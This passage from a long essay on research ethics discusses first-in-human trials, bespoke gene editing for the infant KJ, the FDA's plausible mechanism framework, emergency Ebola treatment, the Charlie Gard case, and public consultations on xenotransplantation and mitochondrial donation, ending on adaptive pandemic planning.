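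Another problem with a numerical ceiling is that nobody can tell whether a first-in-human trial meets it. Showing with 95% confidence that a drug kills fewer than 1 in 1,000 people would take about 3,000 participants with no deaths. Committees that required this evidence would have to reject every first trial of an unfamiliar drug, but if they accepted the sponsor's estimate instead, the ceiling would rule out very few trials. Limits on the dose, the number of people exposed and the speed of the trial are easier to check.

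A stricter limit makes more sense for people who cannot consent. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of research ethics, allows research that is unlikely to benefit such people only if it could help the group they belong to and carries minimal risk and burden. American rules for children also depend on whether a study offers "the prospect of direct benefit", as *More than one and less than many* explains. Ethicists disagree about whether a phase 1 trial can ever offer that prospect. Approval of a first-in-human trial in an infant may therefore depend on a claim of benefit that the committee would rightly discount in a trial of adults.

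### When safety can be learned only by trying

A committee should not approve any first-in-human trial until there is good reason to think the treatment is safe enough, but only treating people can show how safe it is. Ranisch and colleagues call this the translational dilemma and examine it for heritable genome editing, in which doctors would edit an embryo and the resulting person could pass the change on to their children.

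For most drugs, researchers get around the dilemma by giving one adult a tiny dose, waiting, and stopping if something goes wrong. But embryo editing has no equivalent of a harmless starting dose, because an edit in the wrong place is permanent however little of the editor the doctors use. Nobody can stop the experiment after the birth, some harms might take decades or another generation to appear, and the person most affected cannot consent.

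Supporters of a first attempt can point to mitochondrial replacement, in which doctors combine the parents' genetic material with a donor's healthy mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Ranisch and colleagues quote an argument from that debate that nobody could learn whether the technique was safe without licensing the first treatment. Britain licensed it case by case, and in 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported eight births. But eight births are too few to reveal uncommon or late harms, and Britain went ahead only after years of laboratory research and public debate.

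The case for taking the risk is also weaker for heritable editing than for most medicine, because there is usually another way to avoid the disease. Most couples who carry a serious genetic disorder can have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. Very few couples, such as those in which both partners have the same recessive disease, would need editing to have a healthy child related to both of them. Even they could use a donor's egg or sperm, adopt, or have no children. The case for precaution is therefore stronger than it is when treating a sick child, because refusing to edit an embryo does not leave an existing patient ill.

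Philosophers disagree about whether the child could benefit at all. If the parents would not otherwise have had this child, the edit did not rescue anyone from a disease, and some conclude that it can benefit only the parents. Others think that bringing someone into existence can benefit or harm that person. Ranisch and colleagues leave the question open but argue that this doubt calls for a higher standard of safety than in other research.

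One possible standard is that a gene editor must make no unintended changes, but natural reproduction does not meet that standard either, since every child is born with new mutations. Another is that the editor must add no more errors than occur naturally. This is more realistic, but the number of errors is a poor measure of harm. Dozens of random changes may do nothing, while a single change in a gene that suppresses tumours could cause cancer. A committee would therefore need to know where the errors tend to fall as well as how many there are.

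A hospital's ethics committee can check the consent form and the laboratory data, but it has neither the authority nor the expertise to decide for a whole society whether anyone should attempt the birth of a gene-edited baby. *Technology-responsive regulation for genome editing* cites the gene-edited babies born in China as a case where local review failed, and recommends sending high-risk proposals to specialised national or regional bodies.

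## Giving an untested treatment outside an ordinary trial

KJ's gene editor, made for a single child, could not go through the kind of trial that research ethics committees usually review. In an epidemic, when patients may die before researchers can start a trial, doctors also use treatments that no one has yet compared with ordinary care. Sometimes a family asks for a last-resort treatment that their child's own doctors think is hopeless.

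### A drug for one infant

KJ was born in August 2024 with almost no working CPS1 enzyme. A liver transplant could supply the enzyme, but an infant usually has to grow for about six months first, and any rise in ammonia before then can damage the brain. His doctors, Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas and Kiran Musunuru, had spent 18 months developing a gene editor for another metabolic disease in mice and had since learned to work much faster.

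The drug consists of fatty particles that carry the instructions for making an editor, along with a guide that directs the editor to one place in the DNA. Most of the particles end up in the liver. The team tested the drug in cells and mice with KJ's mutation and checked its safety in monkeys. A possible harm had already appeared in a trial of a similar editor for high cholesterol. The company running that trial stopped enrolling patients in 2024 after one patient's liver and platelet tests became abnormal, which it blamed on its particles.

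*Rare Disease Day at NIH offers update on KJ Muldoon* (2026), from NUCDF, a patient foundation for disorders like KJ's, describes how his parents decided. The doctors consulted ethics colleagues before raising the idea. The parents then wrote a list of questions, met KJ's specialists as a group, and kept talking with Ahrens-Nicklas during the four-month project. They were most concerned about how fragile KJ was, how long he might wait for a liver, and the danger to his brain. They also asked how the research could help other children even if KJ had a transplant.

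KJ stayed on the transplant list while the team made the drug, so agreeing to the project did not rule out a transplant. His parents could wait for the laboratory results, and for a donor, before accepting an irreversible edit.

The FDA took about a week to permit the treatment through expanded access, a procedure that lets a doctor give an unapproved drug to a seriously ill patient outside a trial. The hospital's IRB also reviewed the plan. KJ received 0.1 mg per kilogram of body weight on 25 February 2025, 0.3 mg per kilogram about three weeks later, and a third infusion in April. The low first dose let his doctors check for a bad reaction before they tripled it. Repeat dosing was possible because the particles, unlike the viruses in many older gene therapies, do not usually provoke an immune response that rules out a second dose.

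A year after the first infusion, Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (2026) reported no serious side effects. KJ could eat more protein, needed less medication, and had better control of his ammonia levels during colds. He was walking and talking. Ahrens-Nicklas said the treatment "isn't a cure", and KJ now has a milder form of the disease.

These changes are hard to explain without the editor, since a child who makes almost no enzyme would not be expected to start making it. But nobody sampled his liver, which would have been risky, so nobody knows how many cells the editor corrected. One year is also too short to rule out late harms such as cancer.

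### The plausible mechanism framework

KJ's case became a model for US policy. In November 2025, two FDA leaders cited it in an article proposing a new route to approval for such drugs. BioSpace's *FDA’s Bespoke Pathway To Focus on Gene Editing and RNA-Based Treatments* reports that analysts found the proposal short on detail. The agency supplied more in February 2026 in a draft guidance, FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026). It covers treatments aimed at the root cause of a disease in so few patients that a randomised trial is usually impossible. It asks for five kinds of evidence, most of which KJ's doctors had:

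| Evidence | KJ's case |
|---|---|
| A specific abnormality clearly linked to the disease | Mutations in the CPS1 gene |
| A treatment that targets the abnormality or its immediate effects | An editor that corrects one of the mutations |
| A well-described course of the disease without the treatment | Records of other infants with the disorder |
| Confirmation that the treatment hit its target | Shown in cells and mice, but not directly in his liver |
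| Improvement in the patient's health or the course of the disease | More protein, less medication, better control of ammonia |

To get a drug approved, companies must still meet the legal standard of "substantial evidence" that it works, but the FDA expects that one well-controlled study with supporting evidence could be enough. The control can be the patient's own condition before treatment if the improvement is too large to be due to chance or other care.

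The case for giving an untested treatment outside an ordinary trial is strongest when the disease is severe and predictable. KJ's doctors now plan to treat more children with versions of the same editor. SCGE's *Study of LNP.UCD.ABE in Patients With Urea Cycle Disorders* (2026) lists a trial for about seven children up to age five with mutations in any of seven genes. The Philadelphia hospital says good results in five to ten patients could be enough for approval of the whole platform.

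Suppose that, without the editor, 20% of such children would improve as much as KJ did. The chance that all seven would do so is then about 1 in 78,000 (0.2⁷), so seven successes would be strong evidence that the editor helps. If none of the seven were seriously harmed, that would be much weaker evidence of safety, because it is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate of serious harm as high as 35%.

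### When a good mechanism misleads

Critics of relying on mechanism can point to drugs that worked as intended and still harmed patients. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, and that certain drugs suppressed those beats. An American trial then tested two of these drugs against a placebo in about 1,500 such patients, enrolling only people whose extra beats the drugs had been shown to suppress. Of the 755 patients given a drug, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 given a placebo.

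A defender of the framework could fairly answer that extra heartbeats were only a marker of danger, whereas a faulty gene causes the disease. But knowing the genetic cause has not always been enough to find a treatment that helps. A fault in a single gene causes Huntington's disease, and the drug tominersen lowers the amount of protein made from that gene. A trial of 791 people stopped giving the drug in 2021. Participants on the most frequent doses did worse than those on placebo, perhaps partly because the drug lowered the normal protein as well as the harmful one.

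The framework guards against such failures by requiring that patients get better, but this protection is weaker for later versions of an approved editor. Under the draft, a company could rely on a well-supported mechanism to add a version for a mutation that nobody in the original trial had. Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA proposes plausible mechanism pathway for ultra-rare disease therapies*, quotes the US health secretary's argument for this, that a hundred mutations in one gene should not need a hundred trials. The argument is good for the particles and the editor, which are the same in every version. But each new guide could send the editor to different wrong places in the DNA, so every version still needs its own search for unintended edits.

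The lawyer Holly Fernandez Lynch and the physician Steven Joffe support the framework but worry that it will be applied too widely. In Penn LDI's *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), they note that the draft is limited to exceptional cases, but FDA leaders have said publicly that it could extend to common diseases. Their concern seems justified, because a common disease has enough patients for a randomised trial. According to Friends of Cancer Research, some patient groups think the framework is too narrow and want it to accept drugs that slow a disease as well as drugs with dramatic effects. Slowing is much harder to detect without a control group, though, especially if the disease progresses at different speeds in different patients.

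The FDA still listed the guidance as a draft in June 2026, and no final version seems to have followed. In October, the agency issued a second draft, *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), on applying for approval of these products and managing them after approval. RAPS's *FDA issues draft guidance on individualized gene editing products* reports that the second draft covers products with several versions developed under one application. An editor like KJ's will probably not be approved soon, since the trial of seven children is not due to finish until September 2028.

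### Emergency use in an epidemic

The Ebola outbreak that began in West Africa in 2013 eventually killed more than 11,000 people. No drug had been proved to work against the disease. In the summer of 2014, two American aid workers with Ebola received ZMapp, a mixture of three antibodies that had protected monkeys but nobody had tested in people. Both recovered, but two of the first seven people known to have received the drug died.

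The World Health Organization (WHO) convened an ethics panel that August, which concluded that doctors could ethically offer unproven treatments under certain conditions. The WHO developed this advice into a framework for monitored emergency use, which it published in 2016. Doctors may use an unproven treatment outside a trial if:

1. no proven treatment exists;
2. researchers cannot start a trial immediately;
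3. laboratory or animal studies, at least, support the treatment, and a qualified scientific committee judges its likely benefits to outweigh its risks;
4. the national authorities and an ethics committee approve;
5. the doctors have the resources to keep the risks low;
6. the patient gives informed consent;
7. the doctors monitor the results and share them quickly.

Emergency use is meant to last only until researchers can start a trial. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, doctors gave Ebola patients several experimental drugs under the framework from August 2018, and a randomised trial began that November.

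The hurry is needed because doctors can rarely tell from monitoring alone whether a drug works. Mortality among Ebola patients in the three worst-affected West African countries fell from 61.5% in July 2014 to 40.7% a year later as care improved. A useless drug introduced during that year could have appeared to save about 20 lives per 100 patients. Doctors in Sierra Leone gave about 100 patients a combination of statins and blood-pressure drugs, and reported rapid improvement in almost all of them. They published no data that would let anyone check the claim, so other doctors could do little with it.

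A randomised trial of ZMapp began in 2015. Of the 36 patients who received it with standard care, 8 died (22%), compared with 13 of the 35 who received standard care alone (37%). The researchers calculated a 91.2% probability that ZMapp was better, but had decided beforehand to require 97.5%. They had hoped to enrol 200 people but stopped at 72 because the outbreak was ending.

The 95% confidence interval ran from a death rate 36 percentage points lower with the drug to one 7 points higher, so the trial left open both a large benefit and a modest harm. As with lopinavir–ritonavir, a doctor who cared only about survival would have had good reason to use the drug. But the trial could not establish how large the benefit was, or whether patients who started treatment late gained anything.

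The later trial in Congo did not show whether ZMapp was better than standard care, because it compared three newer drugs with ZMapp. About 50% of the patients on ZMapp died, against about 35% on each of the two best drugs. In the earlier trial, 22% of the patients on ZMapp had died. Because the patients and conditions differed, a doctor who compared ZMapp's results in one outbreak with ordinary care in another could have reached very different conclusions, depending on the outbreaks chosen.

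### "Nothing to lose" and the right to try

During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, some doctors and ethicists objected to randomised trials of drugs for the disease. They argued that when ordinary care helps little and most patients die, a promising drug must be better than none, so it is wrong to withhold it from anyone at random. This argument from dominance works only if the drug cannot leave a patient worse off.

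Ebola patients had something to lose, because many survived without any special drug. Suppose 40 in every 100 patients would survive with ordinary care. A drug that saves 6 of the other 60 but kills 8 of the 40 lowers the number of survivors to 38. A drug can harm even a patient who is certain to die, by shortening his remaining time or making it more painful.

The philosopher Alex London adds that such drugs are less likely to help than they seem. About one in ten drugs that enter development is approved, and even that figure overstates an early patient's chance of benefiting. A drug works, if at all, for a particular disease, at the right dose and schedule, and sometimes only with other medicines. Developers usually try many combinations before they find a good one, and an early patient gets one of the first. The odds also tend to be worst for diseases that have no good treatment, since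 drugs for these diseases have often failed repeatedly. In Alzheimer's disease, 99.6% of the drug development efforts counted between 2002 and 2012 failed.

A different argument does not depend on the odds. The bioethicists Udo Schuklenk and Ricardo Smalling hold that dying people are entitled to make momentous choices about their own care. They argue that if a drug is available only inside a trial, patients are coerced into joining and their consent is not valid.

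London replies that withholding a drug is coercive only if the patient was already entitled to it, which is the point in dispute. He accepts that taking an available drug is a personal choice, but treats making it available as a question of policy, because someone has to produce the drug, pay for it and staff the beds, and in an epidemic those staff would otherwise be treating other patients. A bad result outside a trial can also end research on a useful drug, and an apparently good result can lead governments to buy a useless drug.

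He argues that randomly assigning a patient to the drug or standard care does not wrong him if informed doctors could properly give him the drug and equally informed doctors could properly give him standard care. If the trial were forbidden, some patients would still receive the drug and others would not, but nobody would learn which group did better.

This argument is convincing when the drug is scarce or doctors genuinely disagree about it. It is less convincing to a patient who strongly wants the drug and could get it from another doctor, because random assignment takes away an option he values. London could reply that the patient was never entitled to that option and is free to refuse to join the trial. The argument does not count against emergency use when a trial is impossible, as it was for KJ.

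In the United States, the federal Right to Try Act of 2018 lets some patients with life-threatening illnesses take an unapproved drug without asking the FDA or an IRB. They must have run out of approved treatments and be unable to join a trial, and the drug must have completed a phase 1 trial. Patients are more often stopped by a company's refusal to supply its drug than by the FDA, which already allows about 99% of expanded-access requests, often within days. The law does not oblige companies to supply their drugs, though supporters see it as removing a bureaucratic obstacle.

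The law would not have helped KJ, because his drug had not been through phase 1. Several states have since passed versions that cover individualised treatments. But an outside review of a drug like his is worth a week's delay, because only the drug's makers have examined it.

### The Charlie Gard case

Charlie Gard was born in London in August 2016 with a rare inherited disease that depletes the DNA in mitochondria. By the following winter, he was deaf, could not move his arms or legs, and needed a ventilator to breathe. His parents, Connie Yates and Chris Gard, learned of nucleoside therapy, a powder, mixed into food, that supplies the building blocks of mitochondrial DNA. It had seemed to help some patients with a related but milder disease, but nobody had tried it on Charlie's form of the disease, even in mice.

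His doctors at Great Ormond Street Hospital at first considered trying it. After he had a series of seizures in January 2017, they concluded that his brain was too badly damaged for the treatment to help him. They thought that he could probably feel pain, although he could not show it, and that keeping him on the ventilator was no longer right. His parents did not believe he was suffering. They wanted about three months of treatment in America and raised more than £1.3 million to pay for it.

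The hospital took the case to the High Court in February. English courts decide such disputes according to the child's best interests, which include comfort and relationships as well as survival. An American neurologist told the judge that the therapy was very unlikely to help Charlie's brain, though he was willing to try it. Other specialists agreed with the hospital. In April, the judge ruled that the doctors could withdraw the ventilator. The parents argued on appeal that a court should overrule parents only to prevent significant harm, but the higher courts kept to the best-interests test.

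In July, before examining Charlie, the neurologist gave a more hopeful estimate, an 11% to 56% chance of a meaningful improvement in muscle strength, based on a few patients with the related disease. When he examined Charlie, new scans showed that the muscles had wasted too far, and the parents ended their case. Charlie died on 28 July.

The range of 11% to 56% was an estimate for muscle strength, and a decision rule could use it if that were the outcome that mattered. Suppose the discomfort of failed treatment counted as a loss of 2 points for Charlie and success as a gain of 10. Treatment would then be worth trying if the chance of success were above 2/(2 + 10), or about 17%, which lies inside the range. But if success meant being aware of his family and able to enjoy things, the doctors put the chance close to zero, and no plausible weighting would have favoured treatment. If it meant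 staying alive and breathing with less help, the parents could reasonably have thought treatment worth trying. The two sides disagreed more about which outcome mattered than about the odds of either.

They also disagreed about whether trying the therapy would harm Charlie. His parents argued, in effect, that he had nothing to lose, but this depended on his not being in pain, which nobody could confirm. The Oxford ethicists Julian Savulescu and Dominic Wilkinson, who often write together, disagreed too. Savulescu thought a short trial of the therapy should have gone ahead early on, while Wilkinson thought the expected benefit was too small to justify more intensive care.

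The length of the legal dispute is a strong point in favour of Savulescu's view. Charlie spent the whole dispute, about five months, on a ventilator, so he bore most of the burden of a three-month trial and nobody learned whether the therapy worked. The courts could not have known this at the start, and a trial in January might have ended in the same dispute about whether to stop. If the family and hospital had agreed beforehand on the signs of success, as in a time-limited trial, they could at least have argued about whether those signs had appeared.

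### What clinical ethics committees can add

A hospital's clinical ethics committee can help with such a disagreement before it reaches a court. A doctor, nurse or relative usually refers the case. The committee's members talk to those involved and work out which disagreements are about facts and which are about values. They then suggest which options are ethically acceptable. In Charlie's case, a committee could have asked both sides what result would count as a success and what evidence would change their minds.

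In practice, families may have little part in the process. In 2020, an English judge criticised Great Ormond Street after its committee considered another child's treatment without involving the parents. If the committee hears only from the doctors, the family has good reason to see it as part of the hospital's case. It would be fairer to invite the parents, let them bring someone to support them, and give them the advice in writing.

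The best-known evidence on ethics consultations comes from a randomised trial that Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues published in 2003. They offered consultations for about half of 551 intensive-care patients at seven American hospitals whose treatment had raised a conflict over values. Death rates were similar in the two groups. Among the patients who died in hospital, those in the consultation group had spent about three fewer days there. Of the doctors, nurses, patients and relatives interviewed, 87% found the consultations helpful.

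The result suggests that consultations can shorten treatment for dying patients without increasing the number of deaths. It does not show that the decisions were better, and a later trial of routine ethics involvement at one hospital found no clear reduction in length of stay. A 2019 Cochrane review found only four randomised trials of ethics consultations for adults, none of them specifically about untested treatments, and judged the evidence too weak for firm conclusions. The case for using a committee therefore rests mostly on its low cost and the chance that someone outside the dispute will notice a question both sides have missed.

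### Conditions that recur

The same five conditions come up whether the treatment is for one infant or an epidemic:

| Condition | KJ | The first ZMapp patients | Charlie Gard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible mechanism | Editor corrected his mutation in cells and mice | Antibodies protected monkeys | Some success in a related disease; doubtful for the brain |
| No good alternative | Transplant, after a dangerous wait | Fluids and other supportive care | No treatment for the disease |
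| Independent review | FDA and IRB | WHO panel met after the first doses | Courts, which sided with the hospital |
| Consent | Parents agreed after many conversations | The aid workers agreed | Parents wanted treatment; doctors did not |
| Recorded results | Published, with long-term follow-up | Case reports, then a trial | Never treated |

It is permissible to offer a treatment that meets these conditions, but no one is obliged to provide it. Meeting one condition well does not make up for failing another. Charlie's parents were very willing to consent, but their consent did not affect whether the therapy could reach his brain. Similarly, the lack of an alternative does not make up for the lack of a mechanism, since a remedy for an incurable disease can be useless even when there is no alternative.

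Recording results is the easiest condition to neglect, because it does nothing for the patient being treated. Suppose doctors make a different drug for each of 20 patients, and none of the drugs works, but each patient has a 15% chance of improving anyway. On average, three will improve. If only the doctors of those three publish, the literature will contain three successes and no failures.

Reports of failures can be just as useful to the next family. When researchers made a drug for two children with a severe genetic epilepsy, the seizures became less frequent, but both children developed a build-up of fluid in the brain, and one died. Because the researchers reported this, teams working on similar drugs know to look for it. Doctors who plan to give a drug made for one patient should therefore register the case before the first dose, state what they will measure and for how long, and publish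 the outcome whatever it is.

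## Involving the public when a choice affects everyone

If KJ's gene editor had failed, it would have harmed KJ, whose parents had accepted that risk for him. A pig kidney transplant may also endanger people who have not agreed to the risk. The organ could carry an undetected virus, and the drugs that prevent rejection weaken the patient's defences against it. The Government of Canada's *Revised Fact Sheet on Xenotransplantation* describes the worst case as a major new epidemic.

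Suppose a transplant saves the patient's life but has a one-in-a-million chance of starting an epidemic that kills a million people. The expected number of deaths among other people is one, which cancels out the life saved. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected number is 0.001, and the transplant looks well worth doing. Nobody can tell from the available evidence which of these chances is closer to the truth. The patient's consent doesn't settle whether to do the transplant, because he cannot accept a risk on behalf of strangers.

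In mitochondrial donation, the person most at risk is a child who does not yet exist, and a girl born this way would pass the donated mitochondria to her own children. Epidemic measures such as closing schools apply even to people who would refuse them. Nobody can ask everyone for consent in such cases, and if everyone's consent were required, a single refusal would block any policy, including doing nothing. Elected governments therefore decide, but some have first asked groups of citizens to study the question.

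### Canada's consultation on animal-to-human transplants

In 2000, Canada's health minister paid the Canadian Public Health Association, an independent body, to ask Canadians whether the country should proceed with transplants from animals to people, and on what conditions. The association's *Animal-to-human transplantation* (2001) describes six citizen forums with 107 panellists in all. For each forum, the organisers wrote to 2,500 randomly chosen households and picked about 20 people from those who replied, aiming for a balance of age, sex, occupation and background.

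The panellists read background papers and watched a documentary. They then spent a day questioning a transplant recipient and experts in transplantation, infectious disease, law, ethics and animal welfare. On the last day, they discussed the question among themselves and gave their final positions. The association also ran a telephone survey of 1,519 adults, 70% of whom said they knew little or nothing about the subject.

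| Group | Yes (nearly all with conditions in the forums) | Not yet | No | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone survey | 65% | Not offered | 24% | 11% |
| Three forums, at the start | 55% | 7% | 20% | 18% |
| The same three forums, at the end | 49% | 9% | 40% | 2% |
| All six forums, at the end | 46% | 19% | 34% | 1% |

In the three forums that recorded both opening and final views, support for the idea fell by only six percentage points and ended level with opposition, at 49% each. More panellists moved out of the undecided group, which nearly emptied, so opposition grew by far more than support fell. The advisory group that ran the consultation concluded that Canadians turned against the idea as they learned more, but it had compared the opening views in those three forums with the final views in all six.

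The main result, 53% against the transplants, also depends on counting "not yet" as a no. If "not yet" is grouped with "yes, with conditions" instead, 65% of the panellists were open to the transplants eventually. The two answers are hard to separate because some conditions, such as establishing the level of risk, could take years to meet.

The advisory group recommended that Canada not proceed with transplants into people for the time being, continue laboratory and animal research, and write strict laws. The government did not need a new ban to follow this advice, because any trial already required Health Canada's approval. In March 2002, the government told Parliament that nobody had requested a trial (openparliament.ca). *Islet Xeno/transplantation and the risk of contagion* (Cheng, 2015) calls the outcome a de facto moratorium and contrasts it with Australia, where the national research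 council imposed an explicit five-year ban after an inquiry. The consultation may have discouraged researchers from applying in Canada, but its effect is hard to judge because there were no applications to refuse.

### What the transplants have shown since

In January 2022, surgeons in Maryland gave a dying man the heart of a genetically modified pig. He died two months later, and tests found a pig virus that screening had missed. The panellists had been right to doubt that screening would catch everything. They had also feared an epidemic, but there is no sign that the virus spread to anyone else.

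They had also worried about retroviruses in the pig's own DNA, which clean breeding conditions cannot remove. Gene editing can now disable these viruses. In Boston in early 2025, Tim Andrews received a kidney from a pig with such edits. *A Genetically Modified Pig Kidney Kept a Man Alive* (Kuta, 2026) reports that it kept him off dialysis for 271 days and was the first pig kidney to sustain a patient until he received a human one. Euronews' *Man lived with pig kidney as 'bridge' before human transplant* (2026) also reports the human transplant. The FDA has allowed companies to begin formal trials of pig kidneys.

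These cases are good evidence that a pig kidney can give a patient more time, but much weaker evidence about the danger to everyone else. Even if 100 recipients passed on no infection, the true rate could still be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level, and a rate thousands of times lower would still be disastrous if it led to an epidemic. Monitoring recipients and the people close to them therefore matters more than counting successes.

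In the Canadian telephone survey, 71% of people said they would accept lifelong blood tests and possible quarantine if a close relative received an animal transplant. Some panellists wanted recipients to sign contracts with no right to opt out. The terms need to be settled before the operation because participants in medical research can normally withdraw at any time, and a recipient who used that right to stop attending tests after a year would put other people at risk.

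A country that declines to run xenotransplantation trials is still exposed to the risk of infections spreading from trials elsewhere. Cheng repeats a common remark in this debate, that "viruses do not carry passports". Canadians, for example, bear some of the risk of a transplant in Boston, but nobody asked them about it. The *International Xenotransplantation Association (IXA) Position Paper on the History, Current Status* (2025), from the field's professional society, acknowledges that the transplants expose the whole world to a remote risk of a new pandemic and that nobody has systematically consulted the public about the trials.

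### Britain's consultation on mitochondrial donation

Women with faulty mitochondria can pass on diseases that damage their children's brains, hearts and muscles. Mitochondrial donation, the mitochondrial replacement described earlier, gives the child about 20,000 genes from the parents and 37 from the egg donor.

Earlier fertility treatments had faced much less scrutiny. Ranisch and colleagues point out that doctors took the injection of a single sperm into an egg straight from the laboratory to the clinic, and that such innovations often became routine while little was known about their safety. For mitochondrial donation, Britain's fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, consulted the public in 2012. It used several methods at once:

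- Groups of about 30 people in Newcastle, Cardiff and London met twice to learn about the technique and discuss it.
- Interviewers questioned nearly 1,000 members of the public in a representative survey.
- The regulator held two open meetings and a focus group with affected patients.
- Anyone could answer an open questionnaire, and more than 1,800 people did.

The regulator told the government in 2013 that there was general support for mitochondrial donation, provided it was safe enough and properly regulated. The exception was the open questionnaire, where most respondents were opposed. Parliament legalised the technique in February 2015, with the House of Commons voting 382 to 128 in favour. The regulator still had to license each clinic and approve each patient. It did not accept applications until a panel of scientists had completed another review.

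The Newcastle births mentioned earlier are the main result so far. In July 2025, the team reported on 22 women who had undergone the procedure. Seven had given birth to eight children, including identical twins, and another was pregnant. All eight children were developing normally. The share of faulty mitochondrial DNA in their blood ranged from undetectable to 16%, well below the level that usually causes disease.

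The 16% figure means the procedure reduces the danger but does not always remove it, and the share could change as a child grows. Even if all eight children stay healthy, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about 31%.

### Objections to consulting the public

The people who take part in panels are not typical of the public. Of the Canadian panellists who completed a final survey, 69% had a university degree or college diploma, compared with about 38% of the people in the telephone survey. People willing to give up a weekend and read for eight hours beforehand are probably unusual in other ways too. Defenders of panels can answer that the telephone survey was representative but mostly measured first impressions of an unfamiliar subject. Better pay, childcare and a lottery among the people who reply would make panels more representative, though not perfectly so.

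Panellists in the same room hear the same speakers and influence one another, so the 107 panellists were statistically closer to six independent observations than to 107. In Vancouver, two of the 16 panellists favoured proceeding, while in three other cities at least 60% did. Without Vancouver, a narrow majority would have been in favour.

Experts can also influence the result. A transplant researcher who spoke at the Halifax forum had helped draft Canada's proposed safety standard. He noticed that support averaged 57% at the three forums where a member of the drafting group spoke and 36% at the others, and concluded that better-informed panels were more favourable. He may be right, but a speaker who helped write the rules may also make them sound more reassuring than they are. Six forums with different speakers in different regions are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

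His stronger complaint was about the question, which covered everything from whole organs to small capsules of animal cells. On a scale from 1 to 10, the panellists rated the acceptability of transplanting animal cells at 5.6 and animal organs at 4.2, a difference that a single yes or no could not express. In Britain, critics objected to the government's working definition of genetic modification, which covered only changes to nuclear DNA and so excluded mitochondrial donation. People who dislike genetic modification might have answered differently under another definition.

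*The public you want, the public you get* (2024) describes how consultations on animal transplants led researchers to recognise that there are many publics, not one. The Canadian figures fit this, with support at 65% in the telephone survey, 39% among organisations and individuals with an interest in the subject, and 26% among visitors to the website. The way organisers recruit people therefore partly determines the result. Using several methods, as both countries did, at least makes the disagreement visible.

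Deliberation does not always make people more cautious. *Xenotransplantation challenges us as a society* (Kögel and Marckmann, 2020) describes a conference the two organised in Germany, at which citizens discussed animal-to-human transplants over three weekends. The group judged that the benefits outweighed the risks but called for strict regulation. The conference took place in another country almost two decades after Canada's, with better science to discuss, so the different conclusions are not evidence that either group reasoned badly.

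The remaining objection is that governments ignore advice they dislike. British ministers went ahead although most respondents to the open questionnaire were opposed. In this case they had a good reason, because campaigns can flood an open questionnaire, and treating the answers as votes would reward whoever organised best. Defenders of the Canadian forums similarly say that a consultation is valuable because it informs decision-makers of people's concerns and conditions, and that it is not a referendum. This is true, but it also gives governments an easy excuse for ignoring advice. A ministry could make the excuse harder to use by saying beforehand which decisions are still open and answering each recommendation in writing afterwards.

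### Adaptive planning for epidemics

Canada's consultation took about a year and a half from announcement to report. In an epidemic, a government may have days, and whatever it decides will rest on guesses about how the disease spreads and how people will behave. Hadjisotiriou, Marchau and colleagues (2023), in *Decision making under deep uncertainty for pandemic policy planning*, argue that governments should stop trying to "predict and act" and should instead prepare, monitor and adapt. Their procedure comes to four steps:

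1. **Frame the problem.** Planners decide what they are trying to protect (lives, schooling, incomes), whom the decision affects, what limits they face, and what would count as success.
2. **Stress-test the options.** They try each policy against many possible futures, such as a faster virus, a failed vaccine or a public that stops complying. They also vary how much weight the different goals get. The purpose is to find the conditions under which a policy fails, not to find the likeliest future.
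3. **Choose a first action.** They pick a policy that can start at once, and add measures to protect it against the failures they found.
4. **Set signposts and triggers.** A signpost is something to monitor. A trigger is the value at which the policy changes, and planners agree on the response in advance.

If the goals themselves change, a trigger is no longer enough and planners have to reconsider the whole policy.

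A region with 200 intensive-care beds for epidemic patients could use the number of occupied beds to decide when to close bars and ban large gatherings. These measures take 14 days to affect admissions. If the number of patients doubles every seven days, it will quadruple in that time, so the region must act when 50 beds are full. In general, the trigger is the total number of beds divided by 2^(L/D), where L is the delay and D is the doubling time.

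Early in an epidemic, the doubling time might be anything from five to ten days. The trigger would then be 28 beds for the fastest spread and 75 for the slowest:

| Trigger | Peak if patients double every 5 days | Peak if patients double every 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 28 beds | About 195 beds | About 74 beds |
| 75 beds | About 520 beds | About 198 beds |

With the lower trigger, the hospitals cope in both cases, but if the disease spreads slowly, the region closes its bars about two weeks earlier than necessary. With the higher trigger, the region avoids those two weeks of closure but could be 320 beds short. It could start at 28 and raise the trigger once it has measured the doubling time. It should also set a lower number at which the restrictions end, so that they do not continue by default.

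Epidemiologists can calculate this table, but whether avoiding overfull hospitals justifies two possibly needless weeks of closure is a question of values. Citizens' panels could discuss it between epidemics, when there is time. With a trigger agreed in advance, governments might also have improvised less when they paused the AstraZeneca vaccine.

Hadjisotiriou and colleagues admit that there is no hard evidence that their approach will work well in pandemics. They report successes in climate policy and water management, but sea levels rise over decades, so planners of flood defences have time to notice that they chose the wrong signpost to monitor. Planners in a pandemic may have much less time, because the number of patients can double within a week.

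Their main evidence from COVID-19 is a comparison of South Korea and the United States, which found their first cases on the same day. South Korea monitored the epidemic in real time and had prepared contingency plans, whereas the United States, they say, relied mainly on forecasting models. By 17 March 2023, South Korea had recorded 665 deaths per million people and the United States 3,437.

A fivefold difference is too large to dismiss, and age does not explain it, since South Korea's population is older. But the countries differed in many other ways. Obesity, which makes COVID-19 more dangerous, is far more common in the United States. South Korea has no open land border, and it had strengthened its testing and contact tracing after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus. Faulty test kits left American officials with little to monitor in the first weeks. Any of these differences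 could explain part of the gap, even if both countries had taken the same approach to planning.

The contrast between forecasting and adapting is also too sharp, because a trigger usually depends on a forecast. The trigger above assumes that the number of patients will keep doubling for 14 days. The comparison also covers only two countries, chosen after the deaths were known, so it shows only that adaptive planning is plausible. In a fairer test, reviewers would score many countries' plans before the next epidemic and then compare the scores with the results.

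### Sharing unknown risks fairly

A policy can do well overall and still leave some people with most of the danger. *Egalitarianism under severe uncertainty* (Rowe and Voorhoeve, 2019) begins with a choice the British government faced in the 2009 swine flu pandemic. It could spend £1.2 billion, about 1% of that year's health budget, on preparations that included enough antiviral drugs and vaccine for everyone, or spend far less and keep only a limited supply.

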